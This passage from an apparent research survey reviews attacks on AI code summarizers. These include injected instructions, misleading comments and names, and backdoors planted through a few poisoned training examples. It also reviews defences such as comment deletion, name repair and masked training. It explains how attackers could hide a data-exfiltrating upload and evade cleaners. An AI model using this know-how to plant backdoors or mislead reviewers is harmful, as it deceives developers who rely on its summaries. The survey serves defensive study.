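No published study appears to report an attack success rate for injected instructions on free-text code summaries by current models. The nearest experiments score other outputs. *LongPIBench* (2026) tests injections in long inputs, including code review, and *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) measures how often ten models write insecure code when a comment calls for it. Santos-Grueiro scored whether models that analyse compiled programs propose an unsafe action that the attacker planted. Choi and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on malware.

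| Experiment | Output scored | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | Actions by coding agents | Not applicable | Never for four models, 8 of 43 for the smallest |
| *LongPIBench*, seven models | Code review | 9% to 27% | 27% to 80% for simpler injections, 87% to 94% for false authority |
| *Hidden in the Comments* | Generated code | 1.7% to 5.1% | 77.4% to 92.3% |
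| Santos-Grueiro | Proposed actions | 0 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Choi and colleagues | Malware verdicts | Not applicable | 0 of 35 |

The kind of instruction explains part of this range. Programmers often use comments to tell a coding model what to write next, so a model can follow a harmful comment without detecting anything unusual. A blunt order to call malware benign is much easier to recognise. It changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts, whereas a detailed cover story that gave no orders changed 30. In *LongPIBench*, instructions that claimed false authority likewise did far better than plain ones. For one model, a plain instruction had an ASR of 27%, but the attacker's goal came about equally often with no injection, so the instruction probably had no effect.

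Success also depends on the model. The 8 successes out of 43 all came from GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models in that experiment. With so few attacks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 30%. Developers tend to choose small, fast models for jobs that run automatically on every new issue, and they would have the same reason to choose one for a summarizer that reads every uploaded file.

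Two of the Anthropic models in the experiment often completed the legitimate task and also pointed out the injection. This would be the best possible answer from a summarizer, as long as its description of the code was complete. Scoring actions can't confirm that the description is complete, because an agent that reported the hidden instruction but left the upload out of its summary would still have taken no harmful action.

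## Triggers planted in training data

The attacks described so far change only the code. An attacker who can slip examples into a summarizer's training data can also teach the model to give a false summary whenever the code contains a certain pattern, called the *trigger*. Researchers call this hidden rule a *backdoor*. The model summarizes other code normally, so the developer has little reason to suspect anything.

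A summarizer learns from pairs of functions and descriptions. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the functions and replaces their descriptions with a sentence of their own choosing, the target. In the most detailed study of such attacks on summarizers, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, the target was "This function is to load train data from the disk safely". Applied to the running example, the attack looks like this:

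| Stage | Code | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Training, ordinary pair | A function that reverses text | "Reverses the given string." |
| Training, poisoned pair | The same function with the trigger | The target sentence |
| Use, no trigger | `save_settings` | "Writes the settings to a file and sends a copy to a remote address." |
| Use, with trigger | `save_settings` with the trigger | The target sentence |

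The trigger can be a line of dead code. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), a poisoned program has to compile and behave as before, or parsers and tests may catch it. The trigger also has to be rare in ordinary code, so that other people's programs don't activate the backdoor.

### How poisoned examples reach a model

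Many developers train models on public code. CodeSearchNet, the dataset in this study, takes functions from popular GitHub projects and uses their docstrings as descriptions. An attacker could contribute poisoned functions to such a project, or publish a project and pay for fake accounts to make it look popular. Republishing a poisoned copy of the whole dataset would give the attacker more control, but few developers would download it from a stranger.

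Wang and colleagues expect these routes to yield only a few poisoned examples. Earlier experiments, such as those in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), which poisoned 5% of the training data, had assumed many more. Poisoning even 1% of the roughly 500,000 Java functions in CodeSearchNet would mean altering about 5,000. But half of the Java projects in the dataset contribute at least 20 functions, so an attacker who controls one project could plausibly supply 20 poisoned examples.

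The backdoor is easier to trigger in a summarizer than in a model that writes code, because the attacker wrote the code being summarized and can add the trigger before submitting it. A code-writing model takes the victim's prompt as input, which the attacker usually can't edit. *Poison with Style* avoids this problem by using programmers' own coding style as the trigger.

### What counts as success

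Wang and colleagues use one formula for two measures. If D is a set of functions and τ the target sentence, then

Rate(D) = (functions in D for which the model returns exactly τ) / |D|.

This is the ASR when every function in D contains the trigger. When none does, it is the *false trigger rate*, the share of ordinary functions that get the target sentence by mistake.

A program can count successes by comparing each summary with the target sentence, so nobody has to judge whether a summary is false, as they do in attacks on an unmodified model. Every triggered function stays in the denominator, because a clean model would almost never produce that exact sentence by chance. But if the model leaves "train" out of the target sentence, the attack counts as a failure, even though the summary of `save_settings` is just as false.

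In these attacks, performance on clean code is a measure of concealment, because a summarizer that became noticeably worse might never be deployed. Wang and colleagues measure this performance with BLEU. The false trigger rate is also a measure of concealment. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that summarized a million ordinary functions would return the same odd sentence about a thousand times, and someone would probably investigate.

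A developer who tests a poisoned model on part of the poisoned dataset may even prefer it to a clean model. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the data for a summarizer based on CodeBERT. Its BLEU score on clean test functions fell only from 17.69 to 17.55. On test data that was also 10% poisoned, the score rose to 26.08, because the model reproduced the attacker's sentence word for word wherever that sentence was the reference summary.

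### How few examples are enough

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three small code models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. By default they used 10,000 Java functions, passed over the data ten times and tested on another 10,000 functions. They compared three triggers, each about a line long:

- A fixed trigger, the same dead statement every time.
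- A grammar trigger, dead code that varies according to simple rules.
- A model-written trigger, a line of code that CodeT5+ composes to suit its surroundings and that the researchers place inside a comment.

Poisoning one function in 10,000 had no effect. Poisoning ten (0.1%) raised the ASR above 80% for every combination of model and trigger except PLBART with the model-written trigger, which reached 9.4%. Most of the rise came between three and nine poisoned functions. With more than 50, every combination exceeded 95%. False triggers remained rare, with rates below 0.2% for CodeT5 and CodeT5+ when less than 1% of the data was poisoned.

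Fixed triggers worked best and model-written ones worst, perhaps because a constant pattern is easier to learn. The model-written triggers also caused more false alarms. Their only common feature is that they are code inside a comment. Programmers often disable a line by turning it into a comment, so ordinary functions may also activate the backdoor.

For the study's best-known result, the researchers kept the number of poisoned functions at 20 and increased the number of clean ones, up to the complete Java training set of 454,451 functions. The table gives the ASR for the two largest datasets.

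| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 functions | CodeT5, all 454,451 | CodeT5+, 300,000 functions | CodeT5+, all 454,451 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 82.9% | 2.16% | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| Grammar | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| Model-written | Under 2% | 0% | About 49% | 0.02% |

According to the abstract, 20 poisoned samples out of 454,451 (0.004%) successfully implant backdoors. This is true in that the target sentence appeared, but it did so for at most about one in seven triggered functions, and in half the cases for almost none. The paper also reports a rate above 80%, but only for one trigger on one model at 300,000 functions. PLBART's attack success rate was zero at every size from 100,000 to 300,000.

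Chance may have strongly affected some of these figures. CodeT5's ASR with the grammar trigger rose from 10% at 250,000 functions to 51.8% at 300,000, although more clean data should weaken a backdoor. With results this erratic, finding where the attack stops working would take several training runs per setting.

The experiment better supports the more general point that a poisoning rate means little without the number of poisoned examples. At a rate of 0.01%, the attack failed with one poisoned function in 10,000 and worked with 20 in 200,000.

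The wording of the trigger also affects how well the attack works. Wang and colleagues trained models with 96 versions of the fixed trigger, each containing a different uncommon word, and rarer words tended to work better. The correlation was weak for CodeT5 and CodeT5+ (−0.22 and −0.11, the second not statistically significant) and moderate for PLBART (−0.40). Greek letters and emoji absent from the clean training data did better than the average word in 17 of 18 tests, and 16 of the 18 tests produced no false triggers. Longer triggers also worked better. With five poisoned functions in 10,000, adding six to ten words to the trigger gave CodeT5+ an average ASR of 29.6%, compared with 2.4% for one to five words.

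### Settings that strengthen or weaken the backdoor

The default batch size of 1 made these experiments close to the worst case for the defender. Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update of its parameters, so a poisoned example in a batch of one determines the whole update. In a larger batch, clean examples dilute its effect. With ten poisoned functions in 10,000, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from more than 80% at a batch size of 1 to less than 5% at 32.

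Planted triggers may work less well on models trained in larger batches simply because those models have learned less of everything. Ten passes over 10,000 functions give 100,000 updates with batches of one, but only about 3,100 with batches of 32. At a batch size of 32, PLBART's BLEU score on clean code was 2.7, compared with 18.3 for the properly trained model, so it had hardly learned to summarize. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still scored above 17, down from about 19, so their results are better evidence of whether larger batches work as a defence.

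Longer training strengthened the backdoor only up to a point. With five poisoned functions and the fixed trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) on CodeT5+ was over 90% after four passes over the training data, but fell to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to memorize the five functions whole, and so no longer responded to the trigger in other code.

Someone who only uses the summarizer can still change its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved CodeT5's ASR for the fixed and grammar triggers when five functions in 10,000 were poisoned. When 50 or more in 10,000 were poisoned, the ASR stayed above 94% whatever the temperature. The drop may overstate the protection, because a higher temperature makes small changes of wording more likely, and under the exact-match rule an attack counts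 as a failure if a single word changes.

### What the tested defence caught and missed

Wang and colleagues tested one defence, the *spectral signature*, which tries to find poisoned examples before the final training. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation of each function, a long list of numbers. Poisoned functions share a trigger, so their representations should differ from the average in a similar way. If R(xⱼ) is the representation of function j, R̄ the average, and v the direction in which the representations vary most, the function's outlier score is

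scoreⱼ = ((R(xⱼ) − R̄) · v)².

The defender removes the functions with the highest scores and retrains on the rest. Earlier studies reported a precision of over 90% for fixed and grammar triggers at a poisoning rate of 1%.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset with 8 poisoned functions in 10,000 and another with 20 in 300,000. It found none of the 28. The abstract reports this failure for the set of 454,451, but the paper describes tests only on the two smaller ones. The method probably failed because so few examples hardly affect the direction of greatest variation, which then reflects ordinary differences between functions, such as their length.

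The test was also narrow. Following earlier practice, the defence removed 1.5 times as many functions as were poisoned, or 12 from the smaller dataset and 30 from the larger. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues instead removed 10% or 15% of the data. A 15% cut would take 45,000 functions out of 300,000, and even a random cut of that size would remove three of the 20 poisoned functions on average. Their summarizers trained on the cleaned data generally stayed within about a point of the original BLEU score, so the loss of clean data may be tolerable. But they tested no poisoning rate below 1%, and whether a cut that large would stop a 20-example attack is unknown.

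The results of Le, Le-Cong and colleagues at higher poisoning rates show why finding most of the poisoned examples may not be enough. They retrained the summarizer after each cleaning and measured the ASR again. At a 5% poisoning rate, the usual configuration left the grammar trigger's ASR at 100%, while the best of 28 configurations cut it to 4.29%. A configuration's success correlated weakly with the share of poisoned examples it removed (0.31) and much more strongly with the purity of the remaining data (0.76). A defence that removes 95% of 500 poisoned functions leaves 25, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues ten were often enough for the attack to succeed.

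The best configuration also depended on the poisoning rate, which a real defender doesn't know. At 1%, the defence worked well when it measured outliers along ten or more directions (an average ASR of 10.8% after cleaning), but it hardly worked with three or fewer (97.8%). At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions worked slightly better.

Wang and colleagues ruled out other defences before testing. One works only on classifiers, one assumes that the trigger is never in a comment, and one deletes suspicious words without checking that the program still works. *DeCE* (2024) changes the training loss to limit how much any one example can influence the model. Its experiments covered models that write code, not summarizers.

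### From small summarizers to large general models

Most people now get code summaries from models very different from CodeT5 and its relatives. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues took a small step towards these newer models by poisoning 1% of the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After the usual defence, the ASR was still 100% for the fixed and grammar triggers and 25% for a trigger that renames identifiers to suit each function. The model clearly learned the backdoor, but the exact rates are doubtful because every ASR in this test is a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests that there may have been as few as eight triggered test functions.

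Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size with 250, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data. The collapse of CodeT5's fixed trigger between 300,000 and 454,451 training functions fits this finding less well, perhaps because 20 poisoned examples were barely enough to begin with.

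None of this shows how many poisoned docstrings it would take to corrupt the summaries of a large general model. Such a model is trained on public code early on, and is trained to answer requests later, on other data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive that later stage, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one that made a model switch from English to German. However, *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* describes an attack on code encoders (models that turn code into numerical representations) in which the backdoor persists after a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are much closer to the situation of a company that fine-tunes a small open model on public code than to that of a company that operates a large commercial assistant.

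The target sentence is another reason for caution, because it is the same for every function. A reader who saw it above `save_settings` would notice that nothing there loads training data. An attacker who wants to hide the upload needs a subtler rule, such as describing the code accurately but omitting any network activity when the trigger is present. This is probably harder to learn than one fixed sentence, because the correct output differs for each function. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned examples. The exact-match ASR could not measure the success of this subtler attack, because there would be no single sentence to match.

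## Cleaning the code and warning the model

Most people who use a code summarizer can't retrain it, but they can change what it receives. In the notation from earlier, a summary is S = f(P(C)). A defender who can't alter the model f can still add a warning to the prompt P. They can also replace the code C with a cleaned copy g(C), so that

S = f(P(g(C))).

The defender can delete things freely from the cleaned copy, g(C), because nobody has to run it. But the summary then describes g(C) instead of the original code, C, and will omit anything that the cleaning removed by mistake.

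### Asking the model to undo the edits

Zhang and colleagues tried to do all of this inside the prompt, using the same 2023 models and the same task of picking a function's name from a list. They assumed that the defender knows the kinds of edits the attacker makes and has some attacked functions with their correct names.

One defence adds attacked functions to the prompt, each with its correct name. The ordinary prompt already showed the model a few functions with their names, and the researchers added an equal number of attacked ones. They did not test adding the same number of clean examples instead, so some of the effect may come from having more examples of any kind.

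The other defence is to instruct the model to undo the edits. The first version used two queries. The model rewrote the function without false branches and print statements, then named the result. Sometimes it restored the code but still chose the wrong name, and sometimes it failed to restore the code. In one function, GPT-4 removed every edit but GPT-3.5 left one inserted assignment. To save queries, the researchers merged the two steps into a single prompt. The model now returns only a name, so nobody can check what it removed. The attack also renames variables, but the final prompt doesn't mention them because asking the model to restore names worked less well.

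In the table, "clean errors" are unmodified functions that the model named correctly without the defence but misnamed with it.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, examples | Clean errors, examples | ASR, undo instruction | Clean errors, undo instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.49% | 30.15% | 6.43% | 24.71% | 7.41% |
| GPT-4 | 21.04% | 14.63% | 8.06% | 16.57% | 8.21% |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 25.11% | 9.70% | 9.49% | 19.20% | 20.25% |
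| Claude-2 | 22.99% | 10.91% | 13.42% | 20.97% | 17.62% |
| CodeLlama | 53.33% | 66.67% | 25.56% | 74.44% | 50.00% |

The undo instruction lowered the ASR on Claude-Instant-1 slightly, to 19.20%, or 91 of 474 functions misnamed. But with that instruction, the model also misnamed 96 of the 474 functions when they had not been attacked. The attack no longer added any errors, so the remaining 19.20% may be damage done by the defence itself. The perturbed examples had a similar result on both Claude models, with less damage. On GPT-4, the attack still added 6.6 percentage points to the error rate on clean code.

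The number of errors on clean code probably overstates the defence's harm, since some of the original answers were lucky guesses. It also leaves out functions that the model misnamed at first but named correctly with the defence.

Whether a defence is worth its clean errors depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker has edited a share q of the functions, and every wrong name is equally costly, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

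q × (ASR before − ASR after) > (1 − q) × clean errors.

q would have to exceed 56% for GPT-4 with perturbed examples and 77% for Claude-Instant-1 with the undo instruction. Attacks on ordinary documentation are surely much rarer than that. In malware triage, however, one missed attack can do more harm than many bad descriptions of harmless files, which would justify a defence at a much lower q.

### Defence prompts written by a model

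Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the instruction to undo the attack. For one version, they showed it a few pairs of original and attacked functions without explanation, and it wrote a general request to remove unnecessary lines and restore the code. For the other, they also told it which edits the attacker makes, and the resulting prompt lists those edits, including renamed variables. Both prompts require the restored code to be valid and to keep its original logic. The researchers think their own instruction should have required this too.

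These prompts did much better. With the prompt that lists the edits, GPT-4's ASR fell to 3.86%, and its clean error rate was 5.04%. It gave 26 wrong names on attacked functions and 34 on clean ones, out of 670. GPT-3.5's ASR was 6.07%, and its clean error rate was 5.70%. The researchers did not test the other models.

The same defences helped less against Zhang and colleagues' other attack, in which a model writes misleading print statements. The table shows GPT-4's results. The clean errors come from the earlier test because the researchers did not measure them again.

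| Defence | Clean errors | ASR, edits built on the small model | ASR, one print statement | ASR, five print statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% by definition | 21.04% | 18.66% | 21.94% |
| Perturbed examples | 8.06% | 14.63% | 14.93% | 8.81% |
| Undo instruction | 8.21% | 16.57% | 11.79% | 12.69% |
| Model-written, from examples | 4.60% | 4.30% | 12.84% | 17.91% |
| Model-written, listing the edits | 5.04% | 3.86% | 12.99% | 22.24% |

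The prompt that had worked best against the first attack gave no protection against five added print statements, even though it tells the model to remove them. The perturbed examples, which had been fairly weak against the first attack, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) almost to the error rate on clean code. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this reversal. GPT-3.5 remained vulnerable with every defence, with an ASR of at least 38.88% for five print statements.

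Undoing edits also carries a risk for summaries that a test of function names can't reveal. A model asked to remove unnecessary lines from `save_settings` might delete the upload, which is unrelated to saving. It would still choose the right name, so the experiment would count the defence as successful. In the researchers' demonstration, GPT-3.5 dropped the default values of a function's parameters, and both models sometimes placed the function inside a class they had invented.

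### General warnings

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's methods can still warn the model to be suspicious. Thornton added an instruction to treat all comments as untrusted and rely only on the executable code. Under the ordinary prompt, false comments caused five commercial models to miss 14 flaws that they found in uncommented code. There were four such misses with the warning, and ten with a prompt that prescribed a fixed method for tracing data through the program. However, the comments had no significant overall effect even without the warning, so it had little room to help.

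Wu and Nita-Rotaru gave a very similar warning to detectors facing comments that an attacker kept revising. The warning offered little protection and sometimes raised the ASR. They also told the detectors to reach a verdict from the code first, and to change it only after finding a real mistake in their reasoning. This also helped little, because the false comments were still in the detector's input while it judged the code.

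*NameTrap* (2026) tested a one-sentence reminder to avoid security flaws on AI agents that write code in projects where an attacker has chosen the variable names. The reminder lowered the average ASR only from 22.3% to 19.2%. The ASR fell in 13 of 30 combinations of agent and model, rose in 15 and stayed the same in two. The paper's explanation is that the names make the insecure option look like the project's trusted convention, so following it doesn't appear to conflict with the reminder. Even the detailed warning against familiar-pattern attacks, described earlier, left average accuracy unchanged.

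### Deleting the comments

Removing comments before the model reads the code stops false comments from misleading it. Sun and colleagues removed all comments and preprocessor lines (instructions that C and C++ compilers carry out before compiling) from the code that their vulnerability detectors read. The attack success rate fell to zero for every attack that used comments or preprocessor lines, but attacks that renamed identifiers or added dead branches worked as well as before.

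Deleting comments and preprocessor lines also changed verdicts on unattacked code. Llama 3.1 8B correctly flagged 1,685 vulnerable functions after the deletion, compared with 1,552 before it. This increase doesn't necessarily mean the model got better at detecting vulnerabilities, because a model that had become more likely to flag any function would produce the same result. For a summarizer, deleting preprocessor lines is riskier than deleting comments, because preprocessor lines can define values the program uses or determine which parts of it the compiler includes.

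Thornton advises against deleting comments, arguing that weaker models need the context, but the evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek Chat found 93% of the flaws when the code had false comments and 89% after Thornton removed them. It also found 89% in code that never had comments, and by Thornton's own test the four-point drop could easily be chance (p = 0.219). The context it lost consisted of false claims that the code was safe. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher after the deletion.

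The same study has better evidence about honest comments, since accurate ones improved most commercial models by one to three points. A detector would therefore lose little without them, but a summarizer may lose more, such as an honest explanation of who owns `REMOTE_ADDRESS`. A security analyst may not need that explanation, but a new team member would want to know why the function sends anything.

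### Keeping some comments

Wu and Nita-Rotaru looked for a compromise. In one defence, the detector first analyses a copy of the code without comments in a separate query, then receives that analysis along with the full code. This helped substantially with detectors whose design allowed it. In another defence, a separate model sorts the comments and deletes those that nobody could verify from the visible code. This gave the strongest protection on all four detectors.

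The sorting model would keep a comment that correctly describes the file being written, since the code confirms it. It would delete any claim about who owns `REMOTE_ADDRESS`, whether true or false.

Thornton tested a simpler way to use both versions. The model reviews the code once with comments and once without, and the final report includes every flaw found in either review. The same method could help a summarizer avoid omissions, because an upload that a comment hides in one summary may appear in the other. It would not remove inventions, because if a false comment leads the model to report encryption in one summary, the combined summary will mention encryption too. Showing readers where the two summaries differ may be more useful than combining them, since the differences show which statements depend on the comments.

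### Adding the findings of another tool

In Thornton's tests, the best defence was to run a static analysis tool, which looks for flaws without running the program, and have the model verify the tool's findings. Another defence searched the comments for suspicious phrases and warned the model about them.

| Defence | Flaws found | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Delete comments | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
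| Review with and without comments | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Add static analysis findings | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |
| Warn about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |

Without a defence, the four models found 92% to 94% of the flaws in code with false comments, and the warnings appear to raise that rate to 95.1%. But the warnings recovered none of the earlier misses, so these rates can't all refer to the same programs, probably because the defence tests included extra versions of 30 easier programs. The count of 57 misses is also puzzling, since the reported rates imply only about 27 for these four models. The table is therefore poor evidence of how much each defence helped.

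The static analysis findings were also unusually reliable, because Thornton had confirmed in advance that such tools could detect every flaw in the benchmark. In practice, these tools miss some flaws and raise many false alarms. A model that repeated every finding it was given would score well here, because all the programs were vulnerable and Thornton did not measure false alarms.

The idea may work better for summaries than for verdicts. A simple tool can list every call that opens a file or contacts another computer, and the summarizer can be required to account for each one. For `save_settings`, the list would contain `open` and `requests.post`, regardless of the comments. The summary could still give a false reason for the upload, but omitting the upload would be harder. An attacker could give the library function a new local name, so the tool would have to trace such names back to their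 source.

### Rewriting suspicious names

A summarizer needs identifiers, so defenders have tried to replace only the bad ones. Mu and colleagues observed that renaming attacks tend to produce names no programmer would choose, such as `swapBlace` for `swapBlank`. In their system, EP-Shield, a judge model scores the code from 1 to 5 on how natural its names are and how well they fit their roles. EP-Shield treats low-scoring code as attacked, and the model then replaces the suspicious names with more suitable ones. The new names don't have to match the originals, as long as they describe the code.

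The researchers collected more than 50,000 successful attacks on small code models and had GPT-4 score and repair them. They discarded repairs that did not restore the victim model's correct output, then used the rest to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model, to do the same job more cheaply.

The table shows how much of the attacked code and the clean code falls at or below each score in the summarization task, for attacks against CodeBERT. GPT-4 scored the attacked code alongside the original, which a real defender wouldn't have, while EP-Shield scored the clean code.

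| Code counts as attacked if it scores | MHM (random names) | ALERT (names suited to the context) | BeamAttack | Clean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 31% | 19% | 2% |
| 2 or less | 99% | 76% | 57% | 9% |
| 3 or less | 100% | 90% | 82% | 17% |
| 4 or less | 100% | 99% | 97% | 61% |

Mu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2. At that setting, the judge would catch nearly all the random names but miss 43% of BeamAttack's programs. It would also raise false alarms on 9.47% of clean functions. If one file in a hundred were a BeamAttack program, 10,000 files would produce about 57 correct alarms and 940 false ones, so about one alarm in 17 would be correct.

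A false alarm does little harm if the new names are as good as the old ones. Mu and colleagues measured how often EP-Shield flags clean code, but not whether its rewriting makes summaries of that code worse. Their results therefore lack a clean-error figure like the one that changed the interpretation of Zhang and colleagues' defences.

EP-Shield repaired 89% to 91% of the successful attacks on three small summarizers, nearly as many as GPT-4 did (90% to 92%). In one example, a function turns four bytes into a floating-point number. After an attacker renamed `float4` to `F256` and changed other names, the summary was "Calculate the F256 value of two bits." After the repair, it was "Calculate a float from four bytes," which is correct.

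The paper scores summaries with BLEU, so its repair rate does not measure how often the summaries are true. In this example, the attack had reduced BLEU to zero. If a repair only has to bring the score back above zero, as the success rule of Du and colleagues would imply, some repaired summaries may still be false. The test programs also came from the same collection as the training programs. If the researchers had already removed the programs GPT-4 could not repair, the rates are too high.

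EP-Shield kept much of its advantage on a new attack, repairing 87% to 99.5% of the attack's successes in vulnerability detection. It repaired only 69% to 77% when identifying a program's author, a task it had not been trained for.

All these attacks select names that confuse a particular model, so the names often look odd. An attacker who wants a specific false summary has a reason to choose natural names, such as `validate_settings`. The judge is also supposed to check whether a name fits its role, but to do that it has to work out what the function does despite the name, which is the task the summarizer failed at.

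### Descriptions written from the code alone

*TRUSTDESC* combines several kinds of cleaning to describe tools that AI applications use. Developers normally write these descriptions, and a dishonest developer can insert instructions to the model or boast about the tool so that applications choose it over its competitors. *TRUSTDESC* discards the developer's description and writes a new one in three stages.

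1. It finds the function where the tool starts and follows every call from there, which leaves out the rest of the project. A model then examines each function together with the places that call it, and removes branches that can't run in this tool.
2. It deletes all comments and docstrings, cuts every identifier to at most 20 characters and has another model remove boastful words such as "best" from the names. A model then writes the description.
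3. It turns the description's claims into small tasks, has an agent carry them out with the tool and deletes any claim that the results contradict.

Pruning, the first stage, helps even without an attacker. One charting tool contains code for customizing chart styles, but never uses it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the full code, described the tool as supporting custom styles. After pruning, even a smaller open model described the tool correctly. In another case, the third stage caught a claim that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas, when it actually rejects formulas without one.

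The evaluation covered 52 tools and 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the developers' descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. The difference is seven or eight tasks, and half the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have favoured those descriptions. The result is still encouraging for removing comments, because the descriptions written without them were at least about as useful as the developers' own. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description took 26 seconds and cost about one cent.

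Some of the new descriptions also included facts that developers had left out. For example, only the new description of the spreadsheet tool mentioned that it blocks certain unsafe formulas. But the descriptions conveyed missing safety checks less well than missing features. When an agent had to choose between a tool and an altered copy, it chose the copy 41.6% of the time if the copy's security checks had been removed, and 14.5% of the time if two of its features had been disabled.

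*Poisoned* descriptions were easy to stop. The researchers collected seven from public sources, and none of the harmful phrases appeared in the new versions. The design nearly guarantees this because the model never reads the old description.

The system can't be trusted with overtly malicious code, such as a program that steals data. Its threat model assumes that the code does nothing of this kind and leaves that problem to malware scanners. This assumption doesn't hold for a summarizer used for malware triage.

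The pruning could even help an attacker who hides the upload in `save_settings` behind the faulty vowel check from the familiar-pattern attack. If the pruning model mistakes the check for a correct one, it could delete the upload as unreachable, and the model that writes the description would never see it. The third stage wouldn't catch the omission, because it tests only the claims in the description. The evaluation includes no attack of this kind.

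### When the attacker knows the defence

Zhang and colleagues let the defender know the attacker's edits. In practice, the attacker often has the advantage, since anyone can study a published defence and adapt their method to it.

*TRUSTDESC* includes a test of this. Gemini 3 Flash played an attacker, renaming functions and variables to make an agent prefer a tool to an otherwise identical copy. Over 15 rounds, it learned to replace blatant words such as "perfect" with subtler ones such as "efficient". The agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where random choice would give 50%, and the rate did not rise over the rounds. The paper concludes that the system is resilient. But an attacker needs only one good set of names, so the best round matters more than the trend. Even the best round is uncertain, because 12 tools with four tasks each allow at most 48 choices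 per round, so chance alone could move a rate of 50% by about 14 points either way.

Attackers can also evade a cleaner by changing the form of their edits. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) had ten language models rewrite code in a standard form to destroy the triggers of planted backdoors. The models removed almost all triggers made of inserted code. Triggers that express the program's own operations in an equivalent but unusual way survived much more often, and even the most effective model disrupted only 48% of them. A cleaner can delete inserted code because the program doesn't need it, but deleting an unusual loop would change what the program does.

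If a defender deletes comments, an attacker can put the same false claim in a message that the program prints. Lam and colleagues found false print statements almost as harmful as false comments. The defender can't safely delete every print statement, because printing is the purpose of some programs.

The attacker could rename `save_settings` to `validate_settings` and have it print one extra line, "All settings are valid", after the upload. This version has no comments to delete and no dead branch to prune. Its name is 17 characters long, sounds ordinary and contains no boast, so it would pass every rule-based filter described here. The call that sends the data would still be visible, and the summary would depend on whether the model gave that call more weight than the name and the message.

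## Training sturdier summarizers and checking summaries against execution

Developers who can retrain a summarizer can try to make it rely less on names and messages and more on calls such as `requests.post`. Anyone else can compare the summary with what the program does when it runs.

### Training with some of the names hidden

The 2021 paper that introduced the ACCENT renaming attack also proposed a defence. In *masked training*, Zhou and colleagues show the model each function both as written and with a few randomly chosen identifiers hidden behind a placeholder. The reference summary stays the same. If p is the original function, p′ the masked copy and y the reference summary, training minimises

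λ × L(p, y) + (1 − λ) × L(p′, y),

where L is larger the less probable the model finds the reference summary, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part preserves performance on ordinary code. The second penalises the model if it needs every name to arrive at the right summary.

The table shows BLEU scores on Java functions, with up to two identifiers renamed in the attack. These models all predate today's assistants.

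| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, masked training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.58 | 44.84 | 13.23 | 40.10 |
| LSTM (an older kind of network) | 35.47 | 39.60 | 13.08 | 31.88 |
| GNN (also reads a graph of the program) | 39.41 | 36.55 | 16.44 | 19.56 |
| CSCG | 42.39 | 35.39 | 8.85 | 18.37 |
| Rencos | 44.00 | 43.73 | 40.68 | 43.51 |

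Masked training restored almost all of the Transformer's performance under attack but helped the GNN little, and CSCG's score on clean code fell by seven points. Across Java and Python, BLEU on clean code fell in seven of ten cases, mostly by less than two points. Retraining on attacked functions, the more usual defence, worked much worse for the Transformer, raising its score under attack to only 18.10 and lowering its clean score to 34.14.

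The description of the test doesn't specify whether the attacker could try out names on the retrained models or had to reuse old ones. Reuse would explain only part of the Transformer's gain, because names chosen to fool one of the other four models left the ordinary Transformer at 19 to 24, far below 40.

### A curriculum of less and less readable code

Zeng, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning*, developed a similar idea for newer models. Their method, RoFTCodeSum, trains on three versions of each function. The first is the original. The second replaces the function's name with a placeholder, and the third also replaces the parameters and local variables. At the third level, the running example looks like this:

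```python
def func_1(var_1, var_2):
    var_3 = json.dumps(var_1)
    with open(var_2, "w") as var_4:
        var_4.write(var_3)
    requests.post(REMOTE_ADDRESS, data=var_3)
```

Each training step has three parts:

1. Update the model on a batch of original functions, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
2. For each of the two altered levels, make a temporary copy of the model. Train the copy on half of a batch of altered functions, then measure its loss on the other half.
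3. Add the two losses together and update the real model in the direction that reduces them.

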